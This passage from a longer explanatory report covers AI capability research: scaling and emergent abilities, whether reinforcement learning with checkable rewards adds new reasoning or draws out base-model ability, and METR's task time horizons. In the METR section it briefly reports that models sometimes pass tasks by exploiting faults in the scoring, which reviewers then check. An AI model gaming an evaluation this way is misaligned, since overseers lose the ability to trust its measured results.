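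Sutskever's reason for expecting an end still applies. If better data drove much of the past gain, a shortage of good new text would matter a great deal, and filtering can improve a fixed collection only so far. Laboratories now train widely on synthetic data, which is text that models produce. Patel and Han did not test whether it can replace human writing. They have no particular reason to think it can't, but if it can't, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall.

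The scaling formula also does not predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Nobody used it to predict that groundbreaking mathematics would begin at around 0.76. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said of OpenAI's chart that no one had predicted which capabilities would fall where on its vertical axis.

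## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Loss falls smoothly enough to fit a formula as models grow, but the abilities that come with lower loss have often surprised researchers. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. On a chart, the score stays near random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises well above it. If models improve this way, making an old method bigger can produce qualitatively new abilities.

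"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives arithmetic as one example. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. The score rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, in the version with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump at about 10²³ operations.

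Models took longer to improve on Word in Context, a test of whether they can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected the problem was its design, which processes text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that processes it in both directions. But more scale was enough for Google's PaLM, a left-to-right model with 540 billion parameters, which beat chance after being trained using 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

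Wei and colleagues also applied the term to techniques. Prompting a model to write out intermediate steps gave better results than asking for the answer directly, but only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. A laboratory that tried the technique only on small models would have concluded that it did not help.

### How a score can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, accepted the published scores but offered another explanation for their shape. Their argument starts from the smooth fall in loss. As the loss falls smoothly, the probability the model gives to the correct token, p = e^(−loss), rises smoothly. Now suppose the answer has n tokens and the researcher gives credit only if all of them are right. If the errors are independent, then

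share of whole answers right ≈ pⁿ

while the average number of wrong tokens is n(1 − p). The first quantity bends sharply as p approaches 1, and the second is a straight line. For an answer with ten parts, the two scores compare as follows.

| Accuracy per part | Wrong parts per answer, on average | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
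| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising accuracy on each part from 50% to 80% adds only 11 points to the whole-answer score, while raising it from 80% to 99% adds another 80. A researcher who counts wrong parts sees steady progress throughout, while one who counts fully correct answers sees almost no progress and then a steep climb.

Small tests and few model sizes make improvement look even more sudden. If an answer has ten parts and a model gets each part right half the time, only about one answer in a thousand will be fully correct. On a test of 100 questions, the model will probably score zero and appear to lack the ability. Researchers also tend to test only a few model sizes. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and his co-authors could query had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so any gradual rise between the last two would appear on a chart as a single step.

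The formula also explains why, in Wei and colleagues' list, three-digit sums emerge at 13 billion parameters and four- and five-digit sums at 175 billion. A model needs 79% accuracy per digit to get half of all three-digit answers right, and 87% to do the same for five-digit answers. The ability to do longer sums would therefore appear only in larger models, even if accuracy per digit were all that improved with size.

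Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the corrections each answer needed instead of marking it right or wrong, the jump disappeared and performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that was the source of many reported cases. Two scoring methods accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified there: exact match, which requires the whole answer to be correct, and multiple-choice grading, which gives a point only if the model rates the correct option highest.

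They then deliberately produced sudden jumps by changing how they scored models. Small transformers get gradually better at labelling handwritten characters as they grow. But when a network gets credit only for labelling a whole series of characters correctly, the ability seems to appear suddenly. Nobody had previously reported such jumps in image recognition, so this is good evidence that the choice of score alone can create them.

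Schaeffer and colleagues did not show that scoring always causes the apparent jumps, and they said explicitly that language models might still have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had raised the same concern about scoring a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in models whose scores were still at chance. But they thought strict marking was at best an incomplete explanation, because it does not account for why the separate steps of a solution improve when they do.

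### Jumps that survive smoother scores

A smoother score can also mislead, because it may give credit for something other than the ability being tested. A model that can't add, but has learned that the answer to a sum is a number of four or five digits, needs fewer corrections than one that replies with a word.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found a clear case of this. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with the same text, tokenizer and design, and tested them on twelve tasks in English and Chinese. On eight tasks, such as answering questions about a given article, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were the multiple-choice examinations MMLU and C-Eval and a set of mathematical word problems in both languages. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about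 2.2 and then climbed. The threshold was the same for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters.

They then rescored the examinations with two continuous measures. One was the probability the model gave to the correct option, which also stayed flat until the threshold. The other was the Brier score, the measure that had removed the jumps when Schaeffer and colleagues applied it to LaMDA. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but a model can achieve that just by becoming less confident in its guesses. Assigning 25% to each of four options gives a score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and the models did no better than that until their loss fell to 2.2.

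Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size:

performance above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where η is the threshold and f rises as the loss L falls. With a fixed amount of training text, loss depends on the number of parameters N as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the part that a larger network cannot remove. Setting this equal to η gives the size at which the ability appears:

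N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Training on more or better text lowers the loss at every model size, so a smaller model can cross the threshold. This happened on the MMLU benchmark. Wei and colleagues had reported that models needed at least 70 billion parameters to do substantially better than chance, but in 2023 Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored higher than the full-size GPT-3.

In these results, MMLU accuracy stays at chance up to a definite threshold and then rises gradually. Weaker models all score the same, so their scores can't be used to predict the rise, but it is less abrupt than the 2022 charts suggested.

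Studies of other models support the same conclusion. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored the probability of the correct answer in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, and also found that performance on MMLU and a test of common-sense questions stayed flat and then rose. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), small models trained on a toy prediction task gained each of several recall abilities at about the same loss whatever their size, except that the smallest model gained one of them at a slightly higher loss.

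The threshold of 2.2 applies only to the training text and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used, so it cannot be compared with the 0.76 at which OpenAI reported groundbreaking mathematics.

### Differences between training runs

Charts of scores against model size usually show one training run per size. Each run starts with random parameter values and uses the training data in a random order. A number called the *seed* determines both. Training large models many times costs too much, but experiments with small ones show that whether an ability appears can depend on the seed.

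Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition with numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. Suppose that share is 30% at one size, 60% at the next and 90% at the one after. If a researcher trains only one model at each size, the most likely result is a failure followed by two successes, which the researcher will report as a jump at the second size. With other seeds, the jump might appear earlier or later.

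The runs still formed two clusters when Zhao and colleagues scored them on a continuous measure, the worst loss on any token of the answer, so the individual models really did differ in what they had learned. They also found a true threshold, since no single-layer network managed the longer sums, however wide it was. But some runs succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most did, so a chart with one run per size would overstate how large a model has to be.

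They found a similar split in a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values 80 times and trained each copy further on news text mixed with a few exam questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies scored near zero on MMLU and others reached 25% or more. A version with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded every time. This result is weaker evidence about knowledge than it may seem, because a score near zero is worse than guessing. Those copies had failed to learn that the answer should be one of four letters.

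Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause. They used the Pythia models, which include ten training runs with different random seeds at each of several sizes, with copies saved throughout training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but at unpredictable moments. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

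At the same moment, several of the model's attention heads changed. Each head computes its own attention weights, in parallel with the others. To continue a repeated sequence, the model needs one head that attends to the previous token and another that finds the earlier occurrence and copies what came after it. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the copy of the model saved just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, which shows that the rest of the earlier model was nearly ready to do the task.

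This suggests that all-or-nothing success can come from the mechanism itself as well as from how answers are scored. It also helps explain how loss can fall smoothly while abilities jump. In an artificial task with 16 separate rules, the model's loss stayed level for long periods and dropped each time the model learned another rule. Real text contains a vast number of such regularities, so the average loss across them would look smooth even if the model learned each one abruptly. However, the largest Pythia model in these tests was about 400 times smaller than GPT-3, and copying a sequence is much simpler than passing an exam.

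The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps in ability but not all, since researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous scores and in models' internal workings. Researchers do not yet know which changes in behaviour reflect a new internal mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends that anyone claiming emergence use a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompt, and look for internal changes that precede the jump.

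### Predicting an ability before it appears

Wei and colleagues' definition makes emergent abilities unpredictable from smaller models' scores, but other information can help. Snell and colleagues trained weaker models further on examples of the task, a step called finetuning. Finetuned models left the chance level at a higher loss than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt, and more finetuning data moved the point further. They fitted a curve to this shift,

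E(D) = k (log D)^a + C

where D is the number of finetuning examples, E is the loss at which the ability appears, and the other letters are fitted constants. Following the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt gives a forecast for future models without finetuning. On four standard tests the forecasts came within 0.1 of the true loss, often much closer. In the best cases, the method worked with models trained on a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. Since compute in large training runs has grown about fourfold a year, that is roughly a year's warning.

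Another approach is to measure very low success rates accurately. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a 2024 method that can detect success rates far too small for an ordinary test to pick up. Researchers can then use small models to predict the chance of solving a given problem. This works for cases like the ten-part answer, where a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts can score zero.

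Performance on multiple-choice tests is harder to forecast. In a later study, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the difficulty to the probabilities that models assign to the incorrect options. A model that assigns 30% probability to the correct option gets the question right if every other option has 25% or less, but wrong if one of them has 35%. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probability of every option will change as models grow.

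Smooth improvement is also less common than the measurement objection might suggest. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed loss smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores variously jumped suddenly, got worse with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. Small changes in the set-up also affected the results. One test of common-sense questions had an erratic trend in one study and a clean one in another, which offered a different number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues allow that better techniques may make forecasts of task performance more reliable.

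Loss predicts a model's abilities best when the training text stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that, when it does, loss corresponds to ability even across models with different designs and tokenizers. Laboratories rarely keep the text the same, because improving it has been one of their main ways of improving models.

OpenAI has nevertheless made a forecast of this type. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki predicts in the post that further transformative capabilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the 2026 rate that Cotra and colleagues calculated, the loss would take about five or six months to fall from 0.76 to that range. The prediction does not name the capabilities, so it would be hard to prove wrong.

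### When only a complete answer is useful

Smoother scores can remove a jump, but Snell and colleagues point out that the measure that matters most in practice may be all-or-nothing. One wrong digit makes a sum wrong or keeps a bank transfer from reaching the right account. Schaeffer and colleagues agreed that the best score depends on what people want, and knew of no study of whether human judgments have all-or-nothing thresholds.

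If someone gives a model a hundred of the ten-part tasks and it is 80% accurate on each part, about 89 of the results will contain a mistake. The user has to check everything and repair most of it, and may find it quicker to do the work by hand. At 99% accuracy, the user still has to check everything, but only about ten results need repair. Accuracy per part has risen by less than a quarter, while the number of errors per part has fallen to a twentieth. This difference does not come from the marking scheme. For tasks where a partly good answer still helps, such as a first draft of a letter, usefulness grows more evenly. Different uses therefore become practical at different times as the same model series improves.

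Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, wrote in January that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were only incrementally better but had crossed an "invisible capability line", beyond which much harder coding problems became solvable. In *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview published by thetranscriptdesk, the OpenAI researcher similarly said that progress felt sudden because the models had become reliable enough to be useful in practice. These are impressions rather than measurements, but small gains in accuracy per step should produce sudden improvements on long coding tasks.

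Whether an ability is new does not depend on how quickly it became reliable. If early models get 0.1% of ten-part answers entirely right and later ones get 90%, the later models have a new ability, even if accuracy on each part rose steadily. The word "mirage" in the title of Schaeffer and colleagues' paper refers to how suddenly abilities seem to appear. Whether the rise was gradual matters more for planning. A company that tracks partial success can start building a product before the model is good enough to run it. If it counts only complete answers, it will see little reason to start until its competitors can start too.

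## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

The question of whether generative AI is new or repackaged also applies to the training of a single model. After reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a base model can solve far more of them. The training may have added an ability, or it may have made reliable something the base model could already do occasionally. Leading researchers describe it both ways. In Pachocki's view, post-training mostly draws on what pretraining has produced, while Kaplan writes that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Raschka's view is closer to Pachocki's, with pretraining giving a model knowledge and post-training letting it access that knowledge.

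### Training on answers that a program can check

When a model learns from human preferences, its reward comes from a network that imitates human raters. Here the reward comes from a program that can tell whether an answer is right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, mentions several such signals, including a correct answer, the share of software tests that a piece of code passes, the validity of a proof and a score from a simulator. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. One round goes like this:

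1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, each with its working and a final answer. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random from its distribution.
2. A checking program extracts the final answers. In the simplest version, which *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, a match with the stored answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The working earns nothing by itself.
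3. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of the other attempts at that problem.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more likely and those in worse attempts less likely.
5. The updated model writes the attempts for the next batch of problems.

DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). As *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, GRPO uses the average and the spread of the rewards in a group of G attempts. Attempt i gets the score

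Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

where R is the reward. If two of eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it scores +2.65, so a rare success gets a stronger push. If all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the problem leaves the model as it was.

That last case is the main reason to doubt that the method can add anything. If a model solves a problem on 1% of tries, about 8% of its groups of eight tries will contain a success to reinforce. If it solves the problem once in 100,000 tries, only about one group in 12,500 will. DeepMind's later Go programs avoided this difficulty because they played against themselves and every game had a winner.

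### Measuring what a model can do in many tries

To find out whether an ability was there beforehand, researchers give the base model many chances. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem on 1% of its tries, its pass@1 is 1%, its pass@64 is 47% and its pass@256 is about 92% (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶). An ordinary test gives the model one try, so it would almost always record a failure.

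Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from a sample. They generate n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct one. With 10 attempts, one of them correct, and k = 5, it is 126/252, which gives a pass@5 of 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 10% into the first formula would give 41%, and that shortcut is too low on average. OpenAI researchers introduced this estimator in 2021 for programs that write code. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

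A model can score higher than another at pass@1 and lower at pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems on 5% of tries, while the trained model solves 60 of them on 90% of tries and never solves the other 40. With one try per problem, the trained model solves 54 on average and the base model solves 5. With 18 tries, each solves about 60. With 256, the base model solves practically all 100, while the trained model still solves only 60.

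### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found curves that cross this way. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. For mathematics, they used base versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and six tests ranging from school word problems to AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. They gave both versions of each model the same prompt, without worked examples.

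The trained models did better on one try, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% at 128 tries. Two other trained models, chosen because they were strong on AIME, began nearly 30% ahead but eventually fell behind their base models. Nearly all the AIME problems that a trained model could solve were ones its base model could also solve. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one try (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries (pass@256) steadily fell.

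Yue and colleagues also tested how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers. They had each model write 16 answers to two AIME problems, then computed the base model's perplexity on all of them, which is lower for text the model is more likely to write. The trained model's answers fell at the low end of the range for the base model's own answers, so the base model was already likely to write them. Training had mostly made them more likely. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reasoning ability of current RLVR models comes from the base model and is limited by it. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

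The narrowing occurs because the training maximizes the expected reward of a single attempt, and nothing in it favours solving more problems in 256 tries. Since probabilities add up to one, making one approach more likely makes others less likely, including some that were the only way to solve a different problem. Reduced variety was only part of the cause. When Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of a trained model's output to match the base model's, the trained model improved slightly but still did worse than the base model. *On the Limits of RLVR* offers a proof that the training mostly keeps solutions within the base model's range. In practice, that range depends on how many tries one allows, because a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability.

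Models can also pick up new reasoning through distillation, which means training on another model's written solutions. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's much larger R1, and it solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries tested. R1's long solutions came partly from reinforcement learning, so the test doesn't fully separate distillation from reinforcement learning. It also doesn't show whether R1's own, much larger base model could already have written such solutions.

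### Lucky answers and longer training

Pass@k has a weakness in mathematics because it counts lucky guesses as successes. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a chance of about 23% of hitting the right answer to a given problem within 256 tries, and about 64% within 1,024. A base model that has worked out roughly how large the answer should be would need fewer tries.

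Yue and colleagues knew this, so they checked the working by hand on the hardest problems the models had solved, those with success rates below 5%. On the school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. On AIME, it had one for 5 of 6, leaving out an ambiguous case. These results are reassuring, but they cover very few competition problems.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* repeats the comparison with a stricter score, CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. Another language model judges the reasoning. A trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model kept its lead over the base model by this score on recent AIME problems, even at large k, and the paper concludes that RLVR can extend what a model can solve. The training rewards only the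 final answer, but it favours correct reasoning on average because correct reasoning leads to a right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. However, the judging model can make mistakes, and it judges far more solutions than anyone could check by hand.

The programming results are harder to attribute to luck, since a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues found that the versions without reinforcement learning overtook the trained ones here too. But the open projects they drew on had started with models that already had some post-training, so the comparison doesn't start from a base model.

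Another objection is that the training was too short. In ProRL (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Long training tends to narrow a model's output to a few stock answers. To prevent this, they penalized the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, and periodically replaced the reference with the current model so that it could keep learning. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle on which the starting model had failed in every attempt, including one kind absent from the training set. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. In mathematics, where it was already good, pass@k at large k often stayed flat or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had reported.

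ProRL therefore contradicts the general claim but agrees with the particular finding. It also started from a distilled model, which may have failed at unfamiliar puzzles because it got the required format wrong. Some of the improvement on puzzles may come from learning that format rather than from a new ability to solve them.

### Learning to combine skills

Nobody can be certain whether the skills in an ordinary test already appeared in a base model's trillions of tokens of training text. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing functions that alter a string of letters and giving them meaningless names. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model until it could apply each function from its name alone. Then they hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying one function to the result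 of another.

The model learned to combine pairs of functions it had never seen together, and also chains of more than two, although its training had included no chains that long. Two other copies did not learn this: one practised only single functions with reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on correct solutions by ordinary next-token training. What the model learned also carried over to a different kind of puzzle, as long as it already knew that puzzle's separate operations.

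This is a clear demonstration that reinforcement learning can add a skill. It also suggests why tests of school and competition mathematics miss this effect. If the base model can already solve nearly every problem on the test within a few hundred tries, the training creates little pressure to develop new skills, and pass@k could not reveal them anyway.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reached a similar view in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which controlled both the pretraining text and the later problems. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when the model could already solve the problems occasionally. Training on problems well within its ability made it more reliable, and training on problems far beyond its ability had no effect.

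Work in 2026 has tried to move that edge deliberately. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) starts from the fact that standard RLVR learns nothing from a problem when every attempt in the group fails, which happens on the problems that most need a new way of reasoning. A curriculum orders problems by difficulty, so that training on easier ones can lead to occasional success on harder ones, which is enough for the model to learn from them. The paper accepts the test that Yue and colleagues set. If the base model still matches the trained one at large k, training has only shifted probability among solutions the model already had; if problems that were out of reach become solvable with the same number of tries, the edge has moved. The paper concludes that a curriculum can move it. If so, the limit found in 2025 came more from how problems were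 chosen than from reinforcement learning itself, which is roughly what Yue and colleagues had allowed for when they confined their conclusion to current methods.

### From small open models to the largest ones

The experiments of 2025 used small models, with about 100 million parameters at Carnegie Mellon, 1.5 billion in ProRL and at most 32 billion in the tests by Yue and colleagues. Larger models are harder to test this way because outsiders can get the versions from before and after reinforcement learning only if the developer publishes the weights, and 256 tries at every problem on several tests take a great deal of computing. One of the programming models Yue and colleagues tested had trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning.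 Many of the tasks that laboratories now train on also let the model act, observe the result and act again. Yue and colleagues suggested that the lack of such interaction might explain the limit they found.

Positive results carry over to large models better than negative ones. If an 8-billion-parameter model can learn to combine skills through reinforcement learning, there is no obvious reason why a larger model could not. But a short run on competition problems that added nothing is weak evidence that a long run on other tasks would also add nothing. Size could make new abilities either more or less likely to appear. A larger base model has more separate skills to combine and finds rare solutions more often, which gives the training more to build on. But it also solves more of any given test at large k, which leaves fewer problems whose solution would count as new. The crossing appeared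 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with no sign of disappearing as size increased within that range.

The choice of model family is a bigger worry. Many of these studies use Qwen2.5, and *Spurious Rewards* (2025), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, reports that a mathematics version of Qwen2.5 improved by 21 points on a standard test when trained with random rewards, compared with 29 points with correct ones. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so most of the 21-point gain must have come from habits the model already had. Llama models improved little or not at all with random rewards. Qwen2.5 is therefore an unusually favourable case for the view that reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities.

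DeepSeek has published the weights of both R1 and its 671-billion-parameter base model, so anyone with enough computing power could run the comparison at a scale closer to that of commercial systems.

### GPT-4o and o3

The evidence for closed models is only indirect. The best of it comes from GPT-4o and o3, the pair Lorica pointed to, which had similar pretraining losses but very different capability scores. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the fuller set of figures from Kaplan's article. The losses are OpenAI's, and the scores come from Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

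| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A difference of 22 points is large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the same index. On a public index with similar values, kept by the research group Epoch AI, o1 scores 142.67, o3 scores 147.06 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Better pretraining raised scores less over the same period. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its score was 10 points higher, less than half of o3's gain, which came with almost no change in loss. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern as o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

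These figures fit Mowshowitz's conclusion that OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from post-training, but reinforcement learning may not account for all of that progress. OpenAI describes its o-series as trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on written reasoning. AI Futures' *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, an outside reconstruction, describes the training as a combination of reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems and further training on high-quality data. That data can teach a model new reasoning, much as distillation does. o3 also writes out long reasoning before it answers, while GPT-4o usually answers at once, so part of the difference between them comes from extra computation at the time of use.

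The near-equal losses are also less surprising than they look. They are base-model losses, so if o1 and o3 were built on GPT-4o's base model or a close relative, as many outsiders suspect, the figures could hardly have differed much. Also, overfeed.news reports that OpenAI said reasoning in written steps does not reduce perplexity, so this measure could not have shown the gain.

The capability scores don't come from hundreds of tries per problem, so they can't show whether o3's training added abilities or made GPT-4o's occasional successes dependable. Either could explain the jump from 127 to 149. To tell which happened, OpenAI would have to give o3's base model several hundred attempts at the problems that o3 solves, and it has published no such test.

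### When greater reliability is a new ability

Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to judge how useful it is. A model that solves a problem on 1% of tries needs 100 attempts on average, and the right answer then has to be picked out from the wrong ones. Voting among the attempts would not identify it, since any wrong answer that turns up on 2% of tries would get more votes. If a full set of software tests or a proof-checking program can verify the answers, a base model making a few hundred attempts can be a workable, if expensive, product. No such checker exists for a tax question or a diagnosis, so a user given 256 answers would have no way to choose among them.

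Reinforcement learning checks a model's answers during training instead of during use. A laboratory therefore needs stored answers only for training, and the model can afterwards attempt problems whose answers nobody has stored. This works best on tasks close to the ones it trained on. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify as it has in mathematics and programming.

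Reliability and ability are harder to tell apart on long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps and every step has to be right. A base model that gets each step right half the time has a pass@10 of 99.9% on any single step, so by the measure Yue and colleagues use, training has almost nothing left to add. Yet the model's chance of completing the whole task in one run is about one in 10¹⁵, too low for any realistic number of tries to help. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model completes the task about 60% of the time. Training that only brings out existing ability at each step can therefore enable the model to complete a task that was practically out of reach.

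An ability is defined here as a task done at a stated level of reliability. By that definition, reinforcement learning has clearly produced new abilities, and this would be true even if Yue and colleagues were right about every model. The experiments on combined skills show that reinforcement learning can also reach solutions that the base model could not have found in any feasible number of tries, though most of the gains measured in mathematics so far probably did not require such solutions.

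Yue and colleagues' figures suggest that reinforcement learning left much of the base model's existing ability untapped. They trained one model with six algorithms, and each trained version scored over 40 points lower on a single try than the base model did when given 256 tries. A developer who closed half that gap would have a far better product, even if it solved no problems that the base model couldn't.

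## Capability trends and solutions to open problems

Ordinary tests measure several years of progress poorly. A test that GPT-3 failed is usually too easy for a model released five years later, and GPT-3 would score close to zero on any test hard enough for the later model. To compare models that far apart, METR built a scale based on how long tasks take people, and Epoch AI built another by combining many existing tests.

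### How long a task a model can complete

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then tries each task six times, with tools, and a program scores the results. Reviewers check suspicious successes, because a model sometimes passes by exploiting a fault in the scoring. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t. It can be written as

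p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with a horizon of four hours and k = 1. It has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task. It reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person about two and a half minutes.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which tasks are in the first group can rely on the model for those tasks far more than a 50% success rate suggests.

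METR's testers start each task without background, as a new employee would, so they take longer than someone who knows the project. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with complete instructions and a clear way to measure success. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

In the first version of the measurement, from March 2025, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. As models improved, METR began to run out of tasks that were long enough. By January 2026 it had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

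*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurement in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate.

Models did less well on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff did not consider any of the designs clearly useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. This pattern is expected because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. It also means that the 3.6-month figure mostly describes checkable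 work.

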